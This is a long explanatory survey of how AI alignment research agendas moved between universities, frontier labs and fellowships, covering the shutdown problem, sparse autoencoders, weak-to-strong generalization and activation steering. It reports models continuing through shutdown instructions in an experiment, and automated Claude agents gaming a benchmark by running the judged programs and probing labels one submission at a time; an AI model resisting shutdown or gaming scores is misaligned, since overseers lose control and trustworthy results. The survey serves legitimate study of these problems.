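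He chose to break the completeness condition. Somebody may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No single utility scale can represent this, because mint and mint with chips would both have to equal pistachio while differing from each other.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, applies the idea to an agent's possible lives, which he calls trajectories. Under POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories), the agent has preferences between many pairs of lives of equal length, but none between lives of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behavior, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

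Together with other conditions, POST implies Neutrality+, a rule under which the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different life lengths. For example, suppose an agent would make 10 paperclips in a short life and 100 in a long one, and each life has a probability of 50 percent. Resisting shutdown uses up one paperclip and raises the chance of the long life to 90 percent. An ordinary maximizer resists, because doing so raises the expected number of paperclips from 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 to 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 99 = 90. A neutral agent compares 10 with 9 and 100 with 99, so it has no reason to resist.

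Philosophers have long worried that a trader could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers call this irrational, but his argument requires only that the agent be able to do it.

He proposes training neutral agents by lowering the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses lives of the same length, while preventing it from observing its earlier choices. The agent then does best by choosing a length at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in small grid worlds, where agents collect coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. The agents scored close to the maximum both for randomizing between lengths and for collecting coins within the length they had chosen.

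Thorstad objects that the second score obscures a loss in performance. In one example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and pressing lets it collect more coins. An ordinary agent usually presses the button, while a neutral agent chooses at random, however many coins the longer game offers, and so misses some of them. Part of this loss is necessary for the safeguard to work, since Thornley wants to avoid agents that try to stay active longer. The loss is harder to justify when staying active is harmless and useful.

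Thorstad also disputes that Thornley's theorems show how difficult it is to shut down a catastrophic system. The theorems describe an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about human preferences may change its choice in response. Thorstad concludes that the argument needs further assumptions about how little an AI system would care what humans want.

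Other academics worked on different parts of the problem. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends giving an AI system the goal of being shut down, so that a system that escaped control would switch itself off instead of harming people. This deliberately gives up MIRI's requirement that the agent have no incentive to cause its shutdown button to be pressed. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds shutdown instructions to an assistance game, the family of models that includes the off-switch game. By October 2026, the problem had also become a form of software testing. *ShutdownMod* (2026) is a method for turning any record of an AI agent's actions into a shutdown evaluation.

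Thornley kept MIRI's reason for studying shutdown and three of its aims, but he acknowledges that corrigibility requires more. An agent would also have to accept modification, repair safety measures, and keep doing both as it changed itself or created new agents. This last requirement is close to the tiling problem, which Demski continued to work on with funding from donations. Academics developed the part of corrigibility that can be stated as a short game or a list of axioms, while much of the work on successor agents stayed with former MIRI staff.

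Thornley's work, like the off-switch game, began before MIRI gave up its team. *Philosophical Studies* accepted his first paper in April 2024 and published it online on 19 June, days before the researchers left. His later papers continue work on a problem that academics were already studying, and they would probably exist even if MIRI had kept its team.

### Sparse autoencoders after DeepMind's decision

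Google DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders is a better test of how universities respond, because many academics were already using the method at the time. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents these activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to a concept people could understand.

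In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a test of whether the features were useful for something besides interpretability. They tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, and compared the results with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the activations. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, including requests disguised with tricks absent from the training data. They expected a classifier using only a few features to avoid fitting accidental patterns and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

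The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. A classifier using a single feature couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 features could fit it, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when the team gave it the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, so the reconstruction had probably lost relevant information.

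The autoencoders did help find a flaw in the data. One strong feature responded to question marks, and the team realized that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Removing such clues also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could detect flawed data about as well.

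Smith and colleagues said their own result alone wouldn't have justified a change of direction. Negative results elsewhere also influenced them, including tests of removing knowledge from models and steering their behavior. The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, kept them as a tool, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It still wanted work on why the method fails, whether particular flaws can be fixed, and how to train autoencoders more efficiently.

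Much of that list would suit a doctoral student. DeepMind had already released trained autoencoders for Gemma, which saves a university group much of the cost of training its own. A student would also have scores to improve and many papers to cite. Negative results can be publishable too. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels repeatedly found promising results that disappeared when they built a stronger comparison, and they decided that a rigorous negative result was still a contribution. The International Conference on Machine Learning published their paper.

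*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* explains, however, that Kantamneni and Engels did this research in the MATS stream of Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team. They were not continuing work that DeepMind had dropped. Nanda and Rajamanoharan were coauthors, along with Max Tegmark of MIT. Some of the same people therefore contributed to both the academic evidence against sparse autoencoders and the lab's decision.

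Nobody seems to have counted the university papers on sparse autoencoders published since March 2025. One example, *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, applies the method to a network trained by trial and error on a simple task, and studies the many features that never activate. It uses a small model to study a measurable question in a clear gap in the literature, but it doesn't address whether sparse autoencoders can help people detect dangerous behavior in a language model.

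Most academic papers from the first year or two after the decision are probably better evidence of delay than of adoption, because a student who chose the subject in 2024 could easily still be publishing on it in 2027. Student demand also keeps the wider field busy. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academic interpretability researchers, wrote in 2024 that students needed advisors and funders needed grant recipients. An adopter would have to begin sustained work after March 2025, knowing the negative results. Trying to fix the method so that people could find deception in AI systems would continue the original program, while using it to analyze a game-playing network would be extraction.

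### What the Alignment Project paid for

Money influenced academics' choice of topic before the UK government became involved. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) describes $16.6 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. The interpretability grants went to researchers at Northeastern, Princeton, Stanford, Toronto and other universities. The UK fund has spent more and covered more disciplines.

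The Alignment Project started in July 2025 with about £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy spent less than that, around $12 million, on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year. UK AISI now counts more than 60 projects in the fund's first round, which totals over £27 million, with grants ranging from £50,000 to £1 million. Successful applicants can also get computing time and discuss their ideas with an alignment researcher, two things university groups often lack.

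UK AISI invited researchers from outside the field to apply to the fund, including people who might never have considered the topic. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, it introduced an agenda that deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the agenda surprisingly theoretical and broad, citing information theory, game theory and cognitive science.

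The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and helped those applicants refine their plans, including their explanation of how the research would help. An academic could therefore apply with a method and work out its connection to AI risk with the funder.

Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using mechanism design, the study of how rules shape incentives, to examine what an AI system should remember or deliberately forget. The question arises because designers can choose what an AI system remembers, while employers cannot choose what a person remembers. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which would make it easier to predict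 what kind of model it will produce.

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more Stanford projects. Ben Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, will study what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

These projects bring new people to alignment, but none of the four takes over an agenda that its founding organization has left. Van Roy's comes closest to the founders' concerns because it starts from catastrophic risk. The economists' project would make sense even to someone who expects AI to remain controllable, so it is easier for a department to support but also easier to redirect to other applications.

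Ganguli was among the researchers funded for interpretability in 2022, and his new grant is for the predictability of training. His case shows how a professor can move between alignment topics without changing jobs, though the subjects overlap and one case can't establish that he moved because of the funding. It will be clearer whether the grantees have adopted a research agenda once the grants end and they have to choose what to work on without them.

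### The dispute over insularity

Some of the fund's supporters see it as an answer to the long-standing complaint that AI safety researchers are too insular. Transformer argues that these researchers have their own training programs, funders and websites, and that a small group's ideas get too little scrutiny as a result. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that when he was choosing people for a new team, it was much easier to take someone he knew than to vet a stranger.

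The usual defense is that conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Readers also objected that the criticism was out of date. One commenter on the Transformer article pointed to the UK institute's work with traditional academics and said that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference.

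Another reader thought universities were the real problem. In this reader's view, grant committees approve only small, predictable advances, so academics pursue those and then wait for reviewers to demand pointless changes. The field's history gives the complaint some support. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Researchers have to keep working on such a problem outside universities until reviewers recognize it.

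Defenders of slow procedures reply that they catch mistakes and earn public trust, and that grant committees can change what they approve. The UK fund has shown that hundreds of institutions will propose alignment projects when someone pays for them. But a committee can fund only what applicants know how to propose, and it loses its influence when the funding ends.

Each complaint fits one of the two cases. Interpretability researchers had done a great deal of work on sparse autoencoders before careful comparisons with a simple classifier led DeepMind to change course. More outside scrutiny might have prompted those comparisons sooner. Academics working on corrigibility concentrated on shutdown and did much less on repairing safety measures and on the behavior of successor systems, although MIRI had listed both from the start.

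Outside researchers can also question an agenda's premises. Thorstad accepts that AI systems sometimes resist shutdown, and cites an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three leading models kept working through a shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. But he reports that DeepMind researchers eliminated the resistance by explaining more clearly how the models should let themselves be shut down, and he doubts that much about catastrophes can be inferred from the original result. Philosophers who take up the shutdown problem may therefore spend years asking whether it is as hard as MIRI thought, and a university can pay them to do that whatever they conclude.

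## Frontier AI companies

A frontier lab can take up a question without persuading reviewers, but its safety researchers share computing power with product teams. So it helps if they can show how their work benefits the models the company is training now.

Work fits a lab best if researchers can try it on current models and see results within months. It also helps if the work improves how the company trains or monitors those models, and if it depends on access that outsiders lack. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* describes a team whose work fits well. The team studies how people can supervise, constrain and correct increasingly intelligent systems. It also builds monitoring for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and studies how to use the resulting data to train later models.

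Frontier AI companies have abandoned few of their alignment agendas entirely, but they have abandoned parts of many. OpenAI's Superalignment program is the clearest example, because its leaders published their whole plan less than a year before the company disbanded the team.

### The four-year plan

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever argued that this wouldn't work for systems much smarter than people, because people couldn't reliably judge the answers. They proposed building an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then using vast amounts of computing power to have it align more powerful systems.

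The training would rely on scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, and on research into how models generalize to tasks that nobody can supervise. To check the result, the team would automate the search for bad behavior and for suspicious patterns inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. Leike and Sutskever would count the problem as solved only if their evidence convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

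OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to that (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*). OpenAI reviewed the team's allocation every quarter and routinely refused its requests for more. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year.

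Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned, Sutskever stopped directing the team, and nobody else on it had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was reassigning them. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones.

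None of this is evidence that the plan was unsound. The team had less than a year and a fraction of the promised resources, and its best-known experiment had given encouraging results.

### How weak-to-strong generalization works

Researchers can't yet study people supervising superhuman AI, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a small AI model in place of the human supervisor.

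They began by training the weak model on correct answers to a task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The weak model then labeled new examples, making some mistakes. A much stronger model trained on these labels without seeing the correct ones. For comparison, the researchers also trained the strong model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for what it could do. They scored the outcome as performance gap recovered, or PGR:

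PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak model gets 60 percent of the test questions right, the strong model trained on its labels gets 78 percent, and the ceiling is 90 percent. The PGR is (78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 18/30 = 0.6. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes.

A strong model could score 0 by learning to copy its supervisor, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues hoped for better because a strong model has already learned a great deal before this training begins. A model that can write complicated code has probably also learned something about whether the code does what the user asked. The weak supervisor then only needs to draw out that knowledge.

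They tested this on models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which used about ten million times as much computing power in its original training as the smallest. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to 0 with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were closer in size. The third task, which used OpenAI's private data for training ChatGPT, was to predict which of several chatbot answers people would prefer. The PGR there was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, so the method did worst on the task closest to how companies align their models.

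Simple changes helped with some tasks, but no method worked on every task. One change rewarded the strong model for being confident in its own answers even when they contradicted the weak supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. In chess, training a series of models of increasing size, each labeling examples for the next, worked better.

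Burns and colleagues expected the real problem to be harder for two reasons. A superhuman model will probably understand people well, so it would copy human mistakes more easily. GPT-4 had also learned from text written by people who could do the tasks, but no such text will exist for superhuman abilities. Calculating a PGR also requires correct labels, which nobody will have for tasks that people can't judge.

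The experiment was attractive to a lab because it gave quick results without human raters, and a better method would make existing models easier to align. Most of it also required no private access, since any pair of models would work. OpenAI released the code, so people outside the company could continue the work whatever happened to the team.

### Who took which part

Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, quotes his announcement that he would "continue the superalignment mission" with a new team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. Lazzaro thought the job sounded almost identical to Leike's old one. His move came close to relocating work on these three topics from OpenAI to Anthropic, although it isn't clear that most of the 25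 people he left at OpenAI followed him.

Two of his coauthors on the weak-to-strong paper, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Pavel Izmailov, also moved to Anthropic. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who had resigned from OpenAI, including Kirchner, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. By then at least six of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors had left OpenAI.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* says OpenAI cofounder John Schulman was to lead the company's research on the risks of more powerful models. Schulman left for Anthropic about three months later. OpenAI then set up a "mission alignment" team, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's purpose as promoting the company's stated mission, and OpenAI has since moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. OpenAI's Alignment Oversight team works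 on subjects closer to Superalignment's, though the company's advertisement ties even the team's long-term research to systems in use.

| Part of the 2023 plan | Who has publicly taken it up |
|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Leike's team at Anthropic; OpenAI's Alignment Oversight team studies related questions |
| Generalization from weak supervision | Leike's team at Anthropic; university theorists |
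| An automated alignment researcher | Leike's team at Anthropic |
| Automated search for bad behavior | Related work at Anthropic, but no named successor |
| Automated search for suspicious patterns inside models | No named successor |
| Training misaligned models to test the whole set of methods | No named successor |
| Four-year deadline and 20 percent of computing power | No named successor |

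Companies do work that resembles several of the unclaimed parts. Leike's team at Anthropic later added resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and Anthropic uses the open-source tool Petri to search for misbehavior in simulated conversations. But no company still seems committed to combining the parts, testing them together against deliberately misaligned models, and convincing outsiders by a fixed date that the result is safe. A single team could not publish that work as a project of a few months, and a company would have to promise resources years in advance.

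### What university theorists proved

Burns and colleagues had shown that a strong model could outperform its supervisor, but they couldn't say when it would. University researchers quickly took up that question. In May 2024, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur published one of the first answers, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They must have begun before OpenAI broke up the team, so the breakup can't have prompted their work.

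Their theorem covers tasks with numerical answers, where a model's error is the average squared difference between its answers and the correct ones. The misfit is the average squared difference between the strong model's answers and the weak model's labels it trained on. Under certain assumptions, the strong model's error is at most the weak model's error minus the misfit. For example, if the weak model's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the strong model's error is at most 0.20.

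In their geometric proof, Charikar and colleagues represent every possible set of answers as a point, and the average squared difference between two sets as the squared distance between their points. The strong model can reach only some of these points. They assume that this region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and that it contains the correct answers. Training moves the strong model to the reachable point nearest the weak model. The lines from that point to the weak model and to the correct answers form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the weak model to the correct answers is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which are the misfit and the strong model's error.

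The convexity assumption holds when developers retrain only a model's last layer, which is common. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version, with extra error terms, for a limited number of examples and a strong model that can only come close to the correct answers. The theorem is useful because anyone can measure the misfit without knowing any correct answers. But it gives no guarantee if the strong model can copy its supervisor perfectly, since the misfit is then zero. Burns and colleagues feared that a superhuman model that understands people well might do this.

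Other theorists looked to the data for the source of the improvement. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives error bounds that depend on a condition called expansion. Roughly, examples with wrong labels, or no labels, must have many neighbors with correct labels, so that a model can learn the right answer from similar cases. By 2025 the main machine learning conferences were publishing work on the subject. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a paper about choosing weak supervisors, cites at least four theoretical papers from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning and NeurIPS.

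*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) calculates how far a student can outperform its weaker teacher in a very simple kind of neural network. The teacher has a limited number of neurons and the student has infinitely many. At best, the student's error shrinks like the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. The results for the networks themselves rest on an approximation that Oliveira and Paquette haven't proved, although it closely matches their simulations.

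This improvement requires stopping the student's training at the right moment, because a student that trains for too long just copies the teacher. The best moment depends on how complex the correct answer is. Burns and colleagues had earlier raised the PGR on their language tasks by 15 percentage points by stopping early, but they needed the correct labels to know when to stop.

Charikar and colleagues begin with the problem of people guiding AI systems they can't reliably evaluate, while Oliveira and Paquette introduce their work as a question about how networks learn. Oliveira and Paquette's work would interest someone who had never worried about superhuman AI, so it is extraction. Their funders include Canadian research agencies, Google and the US Air Force's research office. The 2023 paper gave theorists a clearly defined problem and a surprising result to explain, which is much of what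 a university group needs.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Leike's team returned to the original goal of automating alignment research and tested it on weak-to-strong generalization. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR). Leike and Kirchner, who had both worked on the 2023 paper, were co-authors.

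Each copy could propose ideas, write code, train models and share findings with the others on a forum. The weak and strong models were small Qwen models that anyone can download, and the task was again to predict which chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the human authors first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The copies reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

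Most of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the strong model first on the half of the examples that the weak model was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps, and reached a PGR of 0.68. A few methods seemed alien to Wen and colleagues. One of these kept only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the patterns inside the strong model, and it scored 0.75. When the agents weren't given different starting suggestions, they soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress.

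It is less certain whether the methods work elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the team tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes this method in its summary as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 in the original experiment. The team may therefore never have tested the best method at that scale.

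The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. In the coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off the answers. They could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could learn the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Unlimited attempts at one test still tend to inflate the final score, so the results on new datasets are better evidence than the 0.97.

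In August 2026 Anthropic reported a follow-up in which Claude tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and flattery. This time the score was how much of the gap to a perfect benchmark result each method closed, and the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent. On deception they averaged 85 percent, while proposals by six experienced safety researchers averaged 20 percent. Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal, though, and the researchers had at most eight hours and no chance to revise their ideas.

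In one test that resembled the old plan, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Within 60 hours it had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But the weaker model could use existing benchmarks to check whether it was succeeding. Superalignment was about cases where no such benchmark exists and people can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

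Anthropic chose measurable failures partly for safety, since an objective benchmark can catch mistakes that a human judge would miss. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that the team hasn't made much progress on tasks that are both difficult and hard to score, even though it devoted a good part of its scalable oversight research to them in 2025, and he isn't sure why. Automated alignment research is one of these tasks, so the team is still some way from the automated researcher that the 2023 plan called for.

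### Whether the labs are making too few bets

Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining UK AISI. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to see belonged inside AI companies, a view he calls "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*. He now thinks the companies' safety work tends to fall within "a fairly narrow space of available strategies", partly because researchers with special access choose projects that need it and can easily come to believe that those are the projects that matter. He also blames shared culture and a degree of groupthink.

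Resolution, which Irving cofounded, goes further. It believes that most safety research at the labs has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. It also thinks that joining a lab to try something else might not help, because people there tend to get drawn into urgent work on the next models. Irving is behind both statements, so they aren't independent judgments. Resolution is also raising money for theory, which gives it an interest in concluding that the labs do too little of it.

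Publication records offer some evidence that companies concentrate on current systems. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams reviewed the safety research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on the safety of many AI systems interacting, or on systems that are safe by design. Arb Research's more recent review also suggests this concentration, estimating that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on adjusting the outputs of existing models. But companies keep some research private, and the people working on outputs may be trying many different ideas.

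The usual defense of the labs is that some research needs their models. Irving accepts this for work that requires reinforcement learning at full scale or complete access to the internals of the most capable systems. Anthropic's experiments show where access matters. Many outside groups could have afforded to run nine agents on small public models for five days, but only Anthropic could then test a resulting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own training systems, where the gain almost vanished.

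Labs may also agree because they have found what works. They compete with one another, so a company that found a better approach would have good reason to use it. *Alignment is not solved* comes close to this defense, since Leike counts it as a success that researchers can now measure progress on scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization with PGR. Without a measure, a research program can go wrong for years before anyone notices. The risk is that labs then prefer the problems they can score, and Leike's account suggests that their methods work much less well on the rest.

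The labs' agreement on an approach would be stronger evidence of its merit if they had reached it separately. Leike worked at DeepMind, then OpenAI, then Anthropic, and several colleagues followed him to Anthropic, so two companies may favor an approach because the same people brought it to both. A lab provides more convincing evidence when it tries an approach and publishes its reasons for giving it less priority, as DeepMind did with sparse autoencoders. OpenAI published nothing comparable about the parts of the Superalignment plan that have no successor.

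## Fellowship and mentorship programs

Fellowship programs mostly let the senior researchers they accept as mentors choose the research topics. If someone who knows an agenda that its founding organization has left becomes a mentor, the agenda can gain several full-time researchers within months. Otherwise, applicants who care about it have no one to apply to.

### How a topic gets fellows

MATS is a nonprofit that runs cohorts in Berkeley and London. *MATS mentor selection*, written mainly by Daniel Filan, calls its selection process a "chain of trust". MATS picks advisors, the advisors rate would-be mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose the specific project.

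For MATS's winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to have only about 80 places. Twelve advisors from nonprofits, frontier labs, policy institutes and grantmakers rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and took some from between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. For applicants in neglected areas, it paid special attention to advisors who specialized in those areas. MATS had around 40 mentors that winter. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 people applied to mentor the next cohort and 57 took part.

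A dozen advisors have a lot of influence over which agendas get help. MATS at first kept their names private so that they would rate candidates frankly. One reader objected that general descriptions of the advisors gave outsiders almost nothing to check, and MATS later published some of the names.

Applicants first choose broad tracks, such as empirical research or theory, and then apply to individual mentors' streams. MATS's *Summer 2026* compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. Mentors differ in how much freedom they give fellows. One cybersecurity stream assigns the project's direction and leaves the tactics to the fellow, while ARC's mentors agree on a project that suits both the fellow and ARC's goals.

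The main phase of MATS lasts 10 to 12 weeks, with a research plan expected along the way and a poster at the end. Some streams spend the first week or two choosing a topic. Ten weeks is enough to run experiments on an existing model, but a newcomer to agent foundations could easily spend that long learning the background.

### What MATS fellows work on

MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest cohort yet. It then added an autumn program, which ended on 4 December, as part of a move to three cohorts a year. MATS pays each autumn fellow $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. The computing budget is much more useful to fellows who train models than to those who prove theorems.

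The posters from two recent cohorts give a rough picture of the research. The counts come from the project lists in MATS (2025) and MATS (2026).

| Area | Summer 2025 (98 fellows) | Winter 2026 (87 fellows) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 21 posters (30%) | 13 posters (24%) |
| Evaluations | 14 (20%) | 6 (11%) |
| Interpretability | 11 (15%) | 17 (31%) |
| Agency | 9 (13%) | 6 (11%) |
| Governance and strategy | 8 (11%) | 8 (15%) |
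| Security | 8 (11%) | 4 (7%) |

Interpretability accounted for 52 percent of presentations in winter 2023–24. MATS thought this was too much and reduced interpretability's share the following winter in favor of evaluations and oversight. The recent rise shows how quickly the mix can change from one set of mentors to the next.

The agency track includes cooperation between AI systems, value learning and other topics as well as agent foundations, so the share for agent foundations is smaller than the table suggests. In summer 2025, four of the nine agency posters were about the behavior of language models. Two by Richard Ngo's fellows were closer to MIRI's old subject, including one on a mathematical theory of agency that would apply at any scale. Demski, Kosoy and Wentworth weren't mentors that summer, and none of the posters continued their programs by name.

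Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, has defended the program's range of research agendas as a "diverse portfolio" that might prove useful in different futures. He was replying to a critic who expected the leading labs to have AI systems produce alignment research. The critic argued that AI would then surpass most of the fellows' discoveries, so MATS should concentrate on training people to find flaws in research. Kidd replied that interpretability could help people audit the AI systems the labs planned to rely on. He also doubted that producing research and evaluating it were so distinct, since two AI systems that generate proposals could criticize each other's work.

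The evidence so far supports the critic's premise. Anthropic already runs automated alignment researchers, and Demski spends weeks checking what AI-generated proofs mean. But a diverse portfolio is still reasonable, because people need to know an agenda well to judge an AI system's work on it.

In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd estimated that about half of the technical research MATS supports is basic research. He counted interpretability and evaluations as basic research, along with agent foundations, so the estimate could be right even if MATS supports very little work on agent foundations. Kidd gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a smaller fellowship, because it mainly supports "blue sky" research that probably won't pay off but might be critical if AI progress goes badly.

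### Activation steering

Activation steering is probably the best example of a method that spread through fellowships without the theory behind it. It came from a group of researchers around Alex Turner, who had developed shard theory with Quintin Pope to explain how learning produces values. In shard theory, reinforcement learning gives an agent many context-dependent drives, called shards, instead of a single goal. Turner and Pope hoped that people who understood how rewards create shards could train AI systems to have good ones.

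MATS supported this work. In early 2023, Turner's group looked for shards in a small network that another team had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, as if it had two competing drives.

The group recorded the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and subtracted one set from the other. Removing this difference from the activations while the network ran made it behave roughly as if the cheese weren't there, without any retraining.

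They then applied the same idea to GPT-2-XL, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own activations. Steering takes four steps:

1. Run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and record the activations at one layer.
2. Subtract the second set of activations from the first to get a steering vector.
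3. Multiply the vector by a number that sets the strength of the effect.
4. Give the model a new prompt and add the result to its activations at the same layer, then let the remaining layers run as usual.

For example, if the activations were (3, 1) for "Love" and (1, 2) for "Hate", the steering vector would be (2, −1), and at a strength of 5 the researchers would add (10, −5). GPT-2-XL's real vectors have 1,600 numbers. With this kind of vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of affection.

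A vector from a single pair of prompts also picks up accidental differences between them. Nina Rimsky, a MATS fellow in summer 2023, reduced this problem with a method called Contrastive Activation Addition, working with Turner, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and others. They used many multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that showed a behavior, such as flattering the user, and one that didn't. They ran the model on each question with each answer and averaged the differences:

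steering vector = average of (activations with the behavior − activations without it)

The accidental differences tend to cancel out over many questions, leaving what the pairs have in common. Rimsky and her coauthors tested seven behaviors on Meta's Llama 2 chat models, including flattery, refusal and a stated wish to survive. Adding or subtracting the vectors made most of the behaviors more or less common. The vectors still affected models that the researchers had already prompted or trained toward a behavior, and they did little damage to general knowledge at moderate strengths.

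In 2025, fellows in a program run by Anthropic adapted the approach to find what they called persona vectors. Their system needed only a description of a trait, such as "evil". One AI model wrote instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, and another answered questions under both sets of instructions. The researchers then compared the second model's average activations under each set. They used the vectors to detect when a model's personality was drifting and to flag training data likely to cause such drift.

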